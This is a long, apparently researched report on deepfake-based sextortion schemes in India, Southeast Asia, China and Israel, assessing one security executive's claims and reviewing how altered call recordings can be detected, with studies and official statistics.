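The call, the clip and the demand in the Indian cases are nearly identical to those Segal describes. Criminals have made such calls in large numbers for years, so this part of his account is believable. Hanging up at once, as he advises, did not prevent the recording in any of the Indian cases, although it may have kept some of the men from being drawn in further.

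The Indian cases match the reported scheme less well in their choice of victims. The callers reached students and pensioners as well as politicians, and their first demands were often low enough for an office worker to pay. A senior police officer quoted in Deccan Herald's *Friendly chats or cyber traps* said that random WhatsApp calls usually come from distant states, while local scammers who select their victims prefer a slower seduction. The group Segal describes combines the two methods, studying a rich man closely and then calling him without any seduction. The Indian cases also don't support his claim that the scheme began with Middle Eastern networks. The victim in Texas shows that Indian gangs could reach people in the United States by 2021.

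A man in India who admits to the call can truthfully say that a stranger rang and he hung up, an explanation many people around him have heard before. That explanation helps a man much less if his recording seems to show a 12-year-old, because people may not believe that the call was unwanted. The blackmailers also don't need a fake policeman to invent a crime, since the clip already appears to show one, and they can threaten to take it to the real police.

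The hospital owner stopped paying after he told an employee, and the man in Ghaziabad learned the truth because his family shared a recording of the fake officer with a colleague. A man whose clip seems to show him watching a child would find it much harder to show it to anyone or ask for that kind of help.

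## Faked sexual images used to extort prominent people, 2023 to 2026

The callers in India could record a man only if he answered his phone, but extortionists who can put his face on another body don't need him to answer. By April 2023, more victims were telling the FBI that someone had made fake sexual images or videos of them. According to the FBI's June 2023 public notice, *Malicious Actors Manipulating Photos and Videos to Create Explicit Content*, the source material came from the victim's social media pages and other websites, pictures the victim had sent on request, and footage captured during video chats. The extortionists typically threatened to show the fakes to the victim's family and friends unless the victim sent money, gift cards, or real sexual images.

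C.A. Goldberg, an American law firm that represents victims of online blackmail, describes a scheme that uses both fake and real nudes. The offender starts a friendly conversation on social media and moves it to a more anonymous service. He then sends the victim an AI-made nude of them, along with a list of their relatives, friends and workplace, and asks for a real nude in exchange for his silence. If the victim sends one, he uses it to make a fake sexual video and demands money. The real picture presumably makes the next fake more accurate, and a victim who has sent it can no longer say that every image is fake.

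Extortionists were faking such pictures long before generative AI. Some of the Israelis who complained in 2014 said it had happened to them. Sixth Tone's *Criminals Doctoring Sex Shots to Blackmail Officials* describes a Chinese case from 2009 in which a photo studio pasted the victim's face onto a picture from a pornographic DVD. Later blackmailers used photo-editing software. Journalists at The Paper, a Chinese news outlet, reviewed 70 court cases from 2009 to 2016 and counted 331 targets, mostly senior officials in government or state-owned companies. Nearly a quarter of the targets, 78, had paid, though this may overstate how often the blackmail worked, because a blackmailer who has received money is easier to convict. AI has since made the fakes better and quicker to produce, but Chinese officials were already paying when the fakes were much cruder.

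### Letters and emails in Singapore

In March and April 2024, people in Singapore received letters at work containing obscene photographs of a man and a woman, with the recipient's face on one of the bodies. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Extortionary Mails* (2024) records more than 70 reports by 19 April. The faces and office addresses seemed to come from public websites. The senders told recipients to email them or face the consequences, then demanded money from those who did. One victim, aged 50, transferred S$20,000 (about $15,000).

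Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, and several members of parliament announced on Facebook that they had received the letters too, according to Bernama's *Singapore Fm, Several Mps Receive Letters With Fake Distasteful Images, Threats*. By 1 May the police had more than 170 reports. This total covered only letters reported in March and April, so the publicity probably led many people to report older letters they had kept quiet about. Police suspected 12 people of supplying bank accounts and SIM cards to syndicates abroad in return for commissions, according to the Singapore Police Force's *12 Persons Investigated Following Police Investigations Into Extortionary Mails Involving Manipulated Photographs* (2024). The police did not say that they had found whoever made the pictures.

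The second wave came by email. From 26 November 2024, more than 100 recipients in over 30 government agencies reported a demand for 50,000 USDT, a cryptocurrency whose value follows the US dollar. Each email included what the sender called a screenshot from a compromising video. According to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Extortionary Emails with Deepfake Images Sent to the Public Service* (2024), the text and picture were identical except for the face. The faces seemed to come from LinkedIn and other open sources. The Star's *Political office holders, govt agencies among over 100 victims of blackmail* (2024) lists five cabinet ministers among the 12 political office holders who received the email, all of them men.

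None of the recipients had reported losing money when the ministry published its figures on 28 November. Some may still have paid, since a man who pays for secrecy is unlikely to tell his employer. But the emails were probably less effective than the letters, because they asked for $50,000 at the outset, while the letters only asked the recipient to get in touch. The government also told the public within two days that the pictures were fake.

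Similar emails had already reached other parts of Asia. In South Korea, 30 local councillors, all men, reported them in November 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the Next Target?* The senders demanded about $50,000 in cryptocurrency and wrote, "We have evidence of your crimes", which is close to the opening message Segal quotes. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ21*, a written answer to a legislator, reports more than a hundred victims there since early November. It describes the pictures as crudely altered and reports no losses or arrests. In March 2025, district chiefs in two Taiwanese cities received doctored photographs by post from China's Hainan province, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. Korean police were investigating whether one organisation was behind their cases. The emails are similar enough that the senders at least shared a template.

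The crime has continued in Singapore on a much smaller scale. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Harrassment Emails Involving Digitally Modified Images* (2026) reports at least three cases between March and mid-April 2026. The senders again used work email addresses and threatened to post the images online and send them to the victim's workplace if he did not reply.

### How ten politicians got the same picture

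On 13 September 2025 Rafizi Ramli, a former economy minister of Malaysia, said that someone had emailed him demanding $100,000. The sender threatened to release a video purporting to show him having sex with a man, and included a blurry screenshot and a QR code for the payment. Free Malaysia Today's *Rafizi tells of blackmail bid using doctored sex video* (2025) reports that Wong Chen, a member of parliament from the same party, had received a similar threat. A member of Wong's staff showed him the email, which had gone to his general office address, and they went straight to the police.

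Wong then compared the two screenshots and said they were identical apart from the faces, down to "the fold of the pillows and blanket". The Vibes' *Police lead probe into AI pornography blackmail targeting PKR MPs* (2025) quotes him calling the blackmailer "lazy and unprofessional" for using the same photograph twice.

The blackmailer had sent the email to at least ten politicians. The communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, announced the next day that he had received it too, and Free Malaysia Today's *Fahmi also targeted in email threats over AI-generated sex video* (2025) lists nine other politicians he named. All the messages had the same wording and apparently came from one address. The Star's *Blackmailed with deepfakes* (2025) raised the count to at least 12 and printed part of the text. The sender claimed to be a private investigator hired by a client to spy on the politician. He wrote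 that he was supposed to hand over his evidence but had thought of the politician's future and contacted him first, and that the politician "should be grateful".

The story about the investigator is fairly plausible because it explains how a video could exist without the victim's knowledge. It stopped being believable once a second politician was shown in the same bed. MustShareNews' *10 Malaysian politicians targeted in AI sex video blackmail, scammers demand S$127K* reports that a newspaper then printed the near-identical frames together. Readers could see the fraud without knowing how deepfakes work. At least two members of parliament only found the email later, in their spam folders. The Star's *Growing list of MPs say they've been targeted with AI lewd videos* reports that all the affected lawmakers refused to pay.

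Ordinary fraud seems more likely than the political motive that Rafizi and Wong both suspected, because the criminals in Singapore and South Korea had sent almost the same email to civil servants and local councillors. Rafizi thought the email might be an attempt to break into his devices. His suspicion is understandable, since Apple had warned him four times in ten months about attacks with commercial spyware.

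Publicizing an extortion scheme does not clear every victim of suspicion. In 2013 Chinese police were arresting gangs from Shuangfeng, a rural county in Hunan, for extorting officials and businessmen with edited sex photographs. TIME's *Sex, Lies and Photoshop* found that many people still believed the pictures were real. Some social media users called the crackdown a smokescreen to protect officials who had misbehaved, and real scandals of that kind were common enough to make the theory attractive. The Malaysian politicians could answer such suspicions by pointing to the identical pillows in their images, but a man who receives a video made only for him has no matching images to point to.

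### Executives and private people

In the summer of 2026, postal workers in Dezhou, in China's Shandong province, found extortion letters aimed mainly at company executives and business owners. The workers noticed the same handwriting on suspicious envelopes in several postboxes, according to *3人用AI合成700多份不雅照，邮寄勒索大批高管* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网). Police intercepted more than 30 letters to addresses across the country, each containing a threat and AI-made sexual photographs. They caught the two people who had been posting the letters and found another 672 still to be sent.

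One of the suspects, a man named Feng, allegedly received the photographs and the targets' details from someone above him and passed them to the two who posted the letters. He made 7,800 yuan (about $1,100) in a little over a month, and the other two received just over 3,000 yuan, which they spent on daily expenses and car hire. The report doesn't mention anyone who paid the blackmailers. The group clearly chose well-off people, as Segal says his group does, but it targeted hundreds of them and would have needed only a job title and postal address to select each one.

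Police found that another gang, in Hubei province, had collected 600,000 yuan (about $85,000). In May 2025, post office staff became suspicious of more than 20 letters that gave a local school as the return address, and the headmaster denied that his pupils had sent them. Police eventually seized over 1,800 unsent letters. The account in 凤凰网's *警方打掉犯罪团伙* (2026) comes from Chinese state television. One suspect gathered names of government and company staff from websites, and the gang found someone online to make the pictures. Some showed couples in bed. Others were fake screenshots of nude video chats, whereas the Indian blackmailers had to make real video calls.

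Experienced officers could see at once that the Hubei pictures were fake, but when police contacted the victims to confirm the facts, most still avoided the subject or flatly denied having received anything. Some explained that, although they had done nothing wrong, they could not have proved their innocence to the people around them if the pictures had spread, and a small payment seemed the easiest way out. Segal predicts this behaviour. Since the Hubei victims hid poor fakes of an affair or a nude chat from the police, it is easy to believe that men would hide a good fake involving a child. In both Chinese cases the post office discovered the crime before any victim is known to have reported it.

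Criminals have also altered images taken from real calls. In September 2026 a man in Indore, India, lost 72,000 rupees (about $800) after a video call arranged through a matrimonial website. Free Press Journal's *AI Sextortion To Fake Trading App* (2026) reports that the scammers allegedly took a screenshot of the call and used AI to turn it into objectionable images. Segal describes the same order of events, though the sum is small for a gang that targets millionaires. Singapore Law Watch's *Scammers using deepfake nude images to demand money from victims in Singapore* reports that a man in Britain faced a faked sexual video of himself in April 2024. He suspected a link to a phone call he had answered from an unknown number and, like the man in Indore, had no colleague with the same picture.

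### Changing the other person

The Singaporean and Malaysian blackmailers kept the bed and the bodies in the picture and replaced a face, much as the criminals Segal describes reportedly do. They added the faces of the politicians they were targeting, whereas in Segal's account the victim's face is real and the woman's is fake.

Wong Chen could deny everything, since he had never been in that room and only the face in the picture was his. The man in Segal's account has to admit to the call and can dispute only the woman's age. His response resembles that of a guilty man who admits only what he can't deny, and the call alone may upset his wife or employer.

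The people he needs to convince also have less evidence to check. A politician's family knows what he looks like and can compare a fake with plenty of photographs of him, but nobody can do this for the girl, because she doesn't exist. The woman who was filmed could confirm that the girl is fake, but she is either working with the criminals or appears in an old recording and doesn't know they are using it.

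The denial by Segal's victim is harder to believe at first than Wong's, but other people may be able to check it because it concerns a single event. The Malaysian email gave no date or place, so a politician could not disprove it by producing a witness. A video call happens at a particular time, and someone else may have been in the room, as one victim's wife was in The Jerusalem Post's account.

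Repetition could help him too, if Segal is right that the group will make these calls in bulk. Criminals who call hundreds of men are likely to reuse the same footage, and perhaps the same altered face. Two victims who compared their clips might then find the same girl in the same room, just as Wong and Rafizi found the same bed. But Rafizi could tell the public what he had received, and a newspaper could print the evidence. These clips could not be published, and few men would dare to compare them privately. The police could compare them, but only if at least two of the men reported the calls.

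## How a recorded call can be altered and how the alteration can be shown

A man can ask an expert to examine the recording even if he has no other victim's clip to compare it with. The criminals have some advantages, because a face is easier to alter in a recording than during a call.

### Why a recording is easier to alter than a live call

Software that fakes a face during a call has to finish each frame almost at once, which lowers the quality. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* reports that live deepfakes still look worse than those made from a recording, despite considerable work on improving them. It also says a face swap looks better when the two people are of the same gender and have similar skin tones and face shapes. A grown woman and a girl of 12 usually differ in face shape, so a swap between them may fit badly however long the criminals work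 on it.

A person on a live call can also test whether the video is genuine. Israel's National Cyber Directorate, which received 250 reports of deepfake videos in a year, suggests asking the caller to show a particular object, according to Ynetnews' *Deepfake video scams emerge as a major cyber threat in Israel*. An experiment in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) timed how long people took to complete a requested gesture on camera. The median was 3.1 seconds for genuine video and 3.6 and 4.0 seconds for two kinds of live face swap, and the delay was most revealing when the gesture covered part of the face. The experiment had only six subjects, so the exact times may not hold elsewhere. A real woman would pass all such tests, and they can't be used on a finished recording.

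Time also lets the criminals discard failed attempts. For *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), a study of how well people recognise deepfakes, Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues made more than 1,000 altered clips. They removed any with obvious faults, such as flicker, unstable features or a visible edge around the new face, and ten people then checked the rest. Extortionists can be even more selective, because they need only one convincing passage. If they send only stills or an extract, as Segal told The Jerusalem Post, the victim may never see the seconds in which the alteration failed, and stills can't show flicker.

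### What stays genuine

If the criminals change only the woman's face, the rest of the clip stays as the camera recorded it. The man's phone will show that he took a video call at that time, and his wife can recognise the bookshelf behind him. Because everything that people close to him can check is true, they are probably more willing to believe that the woman's face is real, which they can't check.

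His expression is genuine too, but he was reacting to something else. If he looked startled or curious when a naked woman appeared, the altered recording makes him seem to react that way to a child. An examiner who studies only his half of the picture will find no sign of alteration.

*Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) explains that deepfake software has to estimate the shape, movement, lighting and texture of the new face, which leaves characteristic errors. People can see some of these errors, but only software can detect the others.

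### Whether an altered face looks more real than an invented scene

The best recent test points against Segal's claim that an altered face looks more realistic than a wholly generated one. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed muted five-second clips to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, in 232 sessions. The volunteers recognised only 52.6% of the wholly generated clips as fake, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two collections that consist mainly of altered faces. They accepted about three-quarters of the real clips in each collection, so the difference was not simply due to greater suspicion of clips in the altered-face collections.

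The averages cover a wide range of results. Volunteers recognised only 42% to 50% of the fakes from the four most convincing sources of face swaps, though each of these figures is based on fewer than 100 answers. They recognised 25.2% of the clips from one generator that builds a video from a single real frame. Since they also mistook 24% of real videos for fakes, they could hardly tell that generator's clips from real ones. A good face swap can therefore be as convincing as many generated scenes, but the study provides no evidence that face swaps are generally more convincing.

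The study used clips of strangers speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer, but the viewers who matter to an extortionist know the victim. A generated video would have to reproduce his movements and his home office well enough to deceive his wife. The victim would also know that the call never happened. Segal's claim is doubtful as a general statement about realism, but more plausible for the victim and the people close to him.

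Software may also detect an altered face more easily than a generated clip. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors, programs that estimate whether a video is fake, on a scale where 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. The detectors scored 75.6 to 94.3 on one of the collections of altered faces but 44.0 to 69.7 on the generated clips, partly because all nine were trained on older altered faces.

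*Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared different face-swapping methods. Detection was 93.7% accurate when the method replaced only the face region, against 79.3% to 84.2% for three other methods. The study tested only one face-only method, so the gap may be specific to that method. There is still good reason to expect some difference because, as Pasternak and colleagues point out, altering an authentic recording can leave mismatches between the changed and unchanged parts, and a fully synthetic video has no unchanged part. An examiner can compare the swapped face with the real room and body that help to convince a family.

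### What an examiner can check

An examiner can first check whether the face matches the rest of the picture. A child's face may not suit an adult's neck, hands or proportions, and the light may fall on it from a slightly different direction. If the criminals altered the whole figure, as Segal's words could mean, comparing the face with the body will reveal less, but the software will have had to generate much more of the picture without errors.

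An altered face may also flicker from one frame to the next, or its edge may show when the woman turns her head. When a hand or hair crosses the face, the software has to estimate what lies behind it, and Yang and colleagues describe blurred eyes and distorted outlines as typical results. An examiner needs the video to find most of these signs, so a man who has received only stills has less evidence of alteration.

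Compression can also leave signs of alteration. Video files save space by discarding fine detail, and an altered face may have lost detail in a different pattern from the wall behind it. This evidence is weaker because the criminals have to save the whole picture again after altering it, which tends to even out the differences.

Call records can be checked against a clip without examining the picture. A phone or app usually records the time and length of a call and the account that made it. A clip longer than the call can't be a simple recording of it. Several of the Indian victims hung up within ten seconds, so a half-minute clip of one of those calls would have to contain repeated or added footage. A clip of the right length proves much less, because the log doesn't show who was on the screen.

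The best evidence would be the unaltered footage. If the callers played an old recording, as the webcam blackmailers in Oued Zem did, the original may still be on a website or another victim's phone. An examiner who found it could match the room and the woman's movements frame by frame and show that only the face differed. That would prove that someone had altered the clip and show that the woman was an adult. If she was live on the call, the criminals may have the only unaltered copy. In either case, the police should do the searching, because the man could break the law by copying or sharing the clip.

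### What messaging apps remove

The clip has usually lost detail several times before it reaches the victim. The calling app compressed the picture during the call, the criminals saved the video before and after altering it, and the messaging app may have compressed it again. *DiffFake* (2025) reports that heavy compression largely destroys the errors that detectors look for, and *Bridging the Gap* (2025) describes the same problem with files shared on social networks.

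Compression does not always reduce detectors' performance by much. In tests reported in *Celeb-DF++* (2025), the average performance of detectors on whole videos fell by 2.2% under one level of compression and by 7.5% under a stronger one. In *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), Lin, Lin and colleagues found that further compression or blurring made little difference to most detectors, but their material came from social media and had probably already lost much of its fine detail.

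Compression can also make a genuine video look fake. It divides the picture into small blocks whose edges sometimes become visible, and *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (2025) reports that these blocks look similar to deepfake errors. An examiner needs the earliest copy available, because a screenshot or a copy that has passed through another app will contain fewer real clues and possibly more misleading ones.

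### How often software and people are wrong

Researchers have rarely studied material like this. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, classified 389 papers on detection methods from 2017 to 2025 and found that 71% dealt mainly with videos of public figures. One paper covered fake intimate images of private people, one covered fakes shared in messaging apps, and none covered live calls. The error rates below come from other kinds of video and may be too low for a short, compressed clip of a call.

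Detectors often do much worse outside the laboratory. Yang and colleagues ran eight of them on fakes collected from five social media and video platforms, and one detector's accuracy fell from 99% to 69%. Detectors improved when the researchers retrained them on newer and more varied fakes.

Ordinary cosmetic filters can also cause errors. One detector in the same study wrongly labelled 27.1% of genuine samples as fake, and heavy skin smoothing raised this to 39.3%. People use such filters on video calls, so a detector might flag a clip that nobody altered after the call.

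Paid products are not necessarily better. Lin and colleagues tested three commercial tools on 173 political videos from social media, and the tools were right 77.3%, 75.1% and 44.5% of the time. Labeling every video fake would have been more accurate than any of the three tools, because 81.5% of the videos were fake.

Human viewers' accuracy varies even more. In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026) paid online workers, nearly all living in the United States, for 960 judgements on 96 videos from two collections. When only the picture had been altered, workers called the video authentic in 58.3% of judgements in one collection, where the median clip length was seven seconds, and 23.3% in the other, where it was 56 seconds. Longer clips give viewers more chances to notice a fault, but the collections also differed in other ways. In both, workers wrongly called authentic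 videos altered in 22.5% of judgements.

Asking more viewers doesn't help catch a fault that most of them miss. When Soprano and colleagues took the majority view of ten workers, false alarms fell to 8.3% of authentic videos, but in the collection of shorter clips the majority still missed 72.2% of the altered ones.

Pasternak and colleagues found much higher accuracy among people they tested in person. Their 80 participants each judged 30 clips lasting 11 or 23 seconds, and could replay them. The 31 participants with normal hearing were right 88% of the time and wrongly rejected 11.2% of authentic clips. The deaf and hard-of-hearing participants were less accurate overall, but did about as well when only the picture was false. The participants may have done better because they had longer to look and had to explain each answer, or because the fakes, which the researchers made with software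 available in early 2025, were easier to detect.

All these people knew that some of the videos were fake, but a wife who receives a clip of her husband gets no such warning. Shock may also keep her from looking closely at the girl's neck.

### What a detector's verdict proves

Suppose the man submits his clip to a detector. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) reports test results for one product that help show what the answer would mean. Miyachi and Uys work for BitMind, the company that makes the detector, but they report its weak results openly. They tested it on 814 videos that had circulated online, 385 of them fake and 429 real. The detector caught 224 of the fakes (58.2%) and missed the other 161. It correctly cleared 370 of the real videos and wrongly flagged 59 (13.8%).

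The chance that a flagged clip is fake depends on both these error rates and the share of submitted clips that are fake. The table applies the rates to two imaginary groups of 1,000 clips, each clip from a man who says someone altered it. Nearly all the men in the first group are telling the truth, and most in the second are lying.

| | 900 altered, 100 genuine | 100 altered, 900 genuine |
|---|---|---|
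| Altered clips flagged | 524 | 58 |
| Genuine clips flagged | 14 | 124 |
| Share of flagged clips that are altered | 97% | 32% |
| Altered clips cleared | 376 | 42 |
| Genuine clips cleared | 86 | 776 |
| Share of cleared clips that are altered | 81% | 5% |

A flag is nearly conclusive in the first group but wrong about two times in three in the second, and nobody knows which group is closer to reality. A police officer who assumes that men accused of this usually lie will give the flag little weight, while one who has met several victims of the same scheme will give it a lot. Other evidence, such as a demand for money minutes after the call, may therefore matter more than a better detector.

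The worst outcome for an innocent man is that the detector labels the fake authentic. At these rates, it would do this with 42% of altered clips, and the criminals could then cite the result as proof that the video is real. In the first group, four out of five clips labeled authentic are altered.

A stricter setting makes a flag more reliable. When Miyachi and Uys limited false alarms to 1% of real videos, the detector caught about 24% of the fakes. In the second group, it would then flag 24 altered clips and nine genuine ones, so almost three in four flags would be correct. But it would miss the other 76 altered clips, so it would not help the men in those cases.

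Actual detection rates for this scheme could be lower, because only part of the picture is fake. On still images, the company's detector caught every fake from some programs that generate a whole picture, but only 41% to 53% of fakes from four programs that fill in part of a picture. Miyachi and Uys explain that when the altered area is small, the score for the whole image stays close to the cutoff between real and fake.

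Even when a detector correctly flags a video as altered, the result doesn't show how old the woman looked before the alteration. An accuser could reply that the man changed the girl's face himself, or that a filter set off the detector. To rebut these claims, the man needs the original footage, a witness to the call or a human examiner who can explain what is wrong with the face.

### Traces that lead to the criminals

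Forensic traces can show who made the clip as well as what happened. In *Traces of Abuse*, Wyss, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue that generative AI makes sextortionists harder to identify because it shortens their contact with the victim. In the older form of the crime, the offender and victim meet on a dating site, move to a messaging app and exchange pictures. The offender may reveal something about himself during a long conversation, and investigators can combine the different account details held by each platform. An offender who can make a sexual image from a public photograph skips these steps and goes straight to the threat. Wyss and colleagues think the payment stage stays the same.

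Their paper uses hypothetical cases and contains no data on investigations, but the argument fits the faked pictures that officials in Singapore and Malaysia received unexpectedly. It fits Segal's scheme less well, because the criminals still have to make a real video call. They need an account or a phone number to do so, and the platform may have login times, IP addresses (which help to identify an internet connection) and an email address. The call request and later messages add more records. These records may lead only to a false name and a discarded SIM card, but Indian police have linked a suspect to an extortion call through a handset's serial number.

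The contact is shorter than in Oued Zem, but AI did not cause that change. The callers in India had already dropped the conversation, and nothing suggests that they needed AI to do it.

AI removes one important lead, the woman's face, which police might have used to identify her or find the original footage. But her body, her movements and the room may still be recognisable.

Altering a recording also leaves traces. A suspect's computer may contain the original recording, earlier versions of the fake and the software that made it, and an online AI service may have records of the files and the account. Wyss and colleagues point out that investigators can usually reach such material only after they have identified a suspect. Until then, the man in the clip probably cannot get the original recording that would clear him. The call log on his own phone is available immediately, but it shows only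 that he answered the call.

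## Evidence for the scheme and its spread, June to December 2026

By early December 2026, six months after the warning, searches of English and Hebrew news had turned up no other public account of the scheme, and no other victim, police report, indictment or official alert in the United States or Israel. The searches could have missed a sealed court file, or a case that a local paper described in different words. But Segal expected the calls to become a mass market, which should have made them easier to find over time.

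### What Segal's claims rest on

Segal describes only one incident, a call that a man received while his wife was with him. The Jerusalem Post gives no name, date or place for it, and does not mention whether anyone at Cyvore examined the altered clip or only heard about it. The article calls the man "one of the victims", so Segal presumably knew of others. But he also thinks most targets keep quiet. If they do, his statement that the attempts had mostly hit people in the United States can describe only the cases that reached him.

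He offered no evidence that Middle Eastern networks were behind the calls. The claim is plausible, since Moroccan blackmailers had recorded men in the Gulf and Israel years earlier, but gangs in West Africa, India and Southeast Asia run the same kind of scheme.

American authorities warn the public about quite narrow frauds. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 37 public announcements from that year, including one about a mail scam aimed at company executives and another about criminals who alter photographs to make a fake kidnapping look real. None of the titles matches the scheme Segal described. The list ends in December 2025, so the FBI may have issued a warning later, but nothing in the list suggests that it had noticed such calls before Segal did.

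The nearest reports from elsewhere match only parts of Segal's account. In January 2026 someone demanded $50,000 from Zahraa Ben Mime, an Iraqi-Tunisian artist, not to release an explicit video made with AI, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Used in Extortion Attempt Against Arab Artist* (2026). The demand was large and the target well known, but the extortionist threatened to expose her, not to accuse her of a crime. *WARNING* (2024), by the Canadian internet safety group The White Hatter, describes an extorted man whose case the group linked to AI. He had taken part in sexually explicit exchanges that he believed were consensual, whereas Segal's victim only answers a call.

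### Israeli cases in 2026

Segal predicted that the scheme would soon reach Israel. Twelve days after his interview, Israeli prosecutors charged four men, aged 20 to 47, with an extortion scheme that also used a false story about a minor. According to the broadcaster Reshet 13, the men posed on Telegram as married women or as a 17-year-old girl, arranged to meet their victims, and then claimed to be police officers, the girl's brothers or the woman's partner. They allegedly beat and filmed the victims and took more than half a million shekels (around $150,000). In some cases they allegedly carried out their threats by posting the footage, along with lies about the victim, in WhatsApp groups they had opened for his relatives and acquaintances.

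Prosecutors in Tel Aviv made similar allegations in November against a gang that used a real 16-year-old as bait, as Ifergan (2026) reports in *השתמשו בנערה בת 16 כדי לסחוט עשרות גברים במיליון שקלים בתל אביב*. Israeli criminals evidently did find that men would pay to escape an accusation involving a girl. But they lured the men to a meeting, and neither report mentions an altered recording.

A case in Nazareth did involve a faked image. Prosecutors accuse a 34-year-old convicted sex offender of taking a woman's photograph from social media, using a computer to make a fake nude from it, and demanding 50,000 shekels (around $15,000) over WhatsApp. The woman went to the police on 15 September. She kept writing to the man with an investigator beside her, and officers arrested him that day at the meeting where she was supposed to pay. Ynet reports that she was in tears and feared for her life.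 The investigator thought the pictures could have seriously harmed her and her family.

The largest collection of secretly recorded Israelis came to light on 5 June, five days before Segal's warning, when Ynet published an investigation into Telegram groups and websites that circulate sexual videos of young men, many of them soldiers. People posing as young women contact a man on Instagram, persuade him to film himself, and record what he sends. One group, active for almost three years, had received more than 16,000 videos and nearly 10,000 pictures. Two others held about 9,000 videos between them. Not all of these show soldiers, and members had uploaded some more than once.

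One man, whom Ynet calls Omri, was 22 and travelling alone after his army service when someone posing as a woman contacted him. The impostor named friends they supposedly had in common and wrote in Hebrew, which Omri took as proof that he was not talking to a program or a foreigner. The impostor recorded him over several days. Omri found out about a year later, when acquaintances rang to say they had seen the videos. In another clip, the impostor's screen showed notifications suggesting that he spoke Turkish.

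These impostors looked up a target's friends before approaching him, much as Segal says his group does, and at least some of them could pass as Israeli. But extortion was rarely their aim. Ynet found one young man who had faced an attempt, and was mainly worried that hostile intelligence services could use the videos to obtain secrets or recruit agents. The army said it was examining the findings. The soldiers were also young, had filmed themselves and had little money. The investigation makes it more plausible that strangers could record Israeli men in large numbers, but it contains no example of the call that Segal describes.

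### The phishing figures and the fake Home Front Command message

Besides the 2,500% rise in phishing attempts, Segal cited a 1,000% rise over the same two years in credential phishing, which aims to steal passwords. Segal also cited 183 newly reported phishing attempts against Israelis on the day of the interview. The Jerusalem Post gives no source for any of these figures. The 2,500% figure probably comes from Cyvore's own data, but the origin of the 1,000% figure is unclear.

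Increases of this size are possible. Phishing complaints to the FBI from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, an increase of nearly 1,600%. But between 2024 and 2025, phishing complaints from this age group doubled while extortion complaints fell by 28%, from 12,618 to 9,111. A rise in phishing is therefore poor evidence of a rise in extortion.

The article also credits Cyvore's link-checking tool with helping Israel identify a text message made to look as if it came from the Home Front Command, the army body that tells civilians when to take shelter. The message would have installed an app that gave hostile actors full access to the phone. Klepper (2026), in *There are a lot more attacks happening that aren't being reported*, provides independent evidence of a very similar attack, in which some Israelis with Android phones received texts as they fled an Iranian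 missile strike in March. The texts contained a link that promised information about bomb shelters but installed spyware. Klepper's account relies on Check Point, a much larger Israeli security company, and mentions neither Cyvore nor the Home Front Command. The attack was probably real, but only Cyvore's chief executive vouches for the company's part in exposing it. A link-checking tool could well have helped. That would show that Cyvore is good at spotting malicious links, but a man may answer a stranger's video call without ever receiving such a link.

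### What the official figures count

The FBI received 89,129 extortion complaints in 2025, with losses of $122.5 million. It also counted more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion. The following table covers the sextortion complaints in which the victim's age is known, and its last column gives the average loss per complaint.

| Age | Complaints | Losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
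| Under 20 | 11,316 | $1,297,653 | $115 |
| 20–29 | 22,061 | $7,282,686 | $330 |
| 30–39 | 11,855 | $8,063,178 | $680 |
| 40–49 | 7,791 | $6,507,936 | $835 |
| 50–59 | 5,139 | $6,186,794 | $1,204 |
| 60 and over | 6,121 | $14,894,547 | $2,433 |

People in their twenties complain most often, but the average loss rises with every age group and is about 21 times as high for the oldest as for the youngest. Many complainants paid nothing, so the average loss among those who paid is higher. The pattern supports Segal's view that established people are worth pursuing, but it doesn't show that criminals already single them out, because the same demand will bring in more from someone with savings.

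Of the extortion complaints, 1,764, or 2%, mentioned AI, with losses of $2.9 million. The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" whenever the information submitted refers to AI, so the figure leaves out victims who never suspected a fake and includes some who wrongly suspected one. Segal's victims should be unusually likely to mention AI, because they know that the woman on the call was an adult, but nobody could identify them from the published totals. The FBI's definition of extortion covers threats of prosecution as well as public exposure, and each complaint gets only one crime type. The figures for 2026 will probably not appear until spring 2027.

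Figures from other countries cover the older form of the crime. *Swipe right for sextortion*, by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, counts more than 3,300 reports in 2025. Males made 86% of them, and men aged 18 to 24 made 42%. First contact often came through Tinder, Instagram or Grindr, and the blackmailer usually sent someone else's nudes to get nudes of the victim in return. eSafety says offenders now use generative AI to invent attractive characters and tidy up their scripts. This makes the approach more convincing, but the blackmail material is still a real picture of the victim.

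Reports about minors are rising quickly. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for child abuse reports, had received more than 40,000 reports of financial sextortion by August 2026, compared with 50,000 in all of 2025, according to FRONTLINE's *A Canadian Teen Was Blackmailed After Sending Nude Images* (2026).

The available Israeli figures are less informative because they don't cover grown men who face a false accusation. Most of the National Cyber Directorate's 250 reports of deepfake videos in a year concerned impersonations of public figures, Ynetnews reported. In the first half of 2025, sextortion was the most common sexual offence reported for boys at Israel's 105 hotline, which handles online harm to children, and most of those boys were 14 to 17, according to Ynet.

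### What silence can and cannot show

Surveys can reach victims who never complain to anyone. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports a mid-2023 survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries, including the United States but not Israel. Among all respondents, 14.5% said that someone had threatened to share a nude or sexual image of them since they turned 18. Among men, the figure was 15.7%. In answer to a separate question, 9.4% of men said that someone had digitally altered a picture without permission to show them nude or in a sexual way.

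These high figures mostly don't describe extortion by strangers. Among victims of any kind of image abuse, almost half said a current or former partner was responsible for their most significant experience. The survey would also tend to miss Segal's victims, because there is no nude image of a man who only watched, and he could honestly answer no to both questions.

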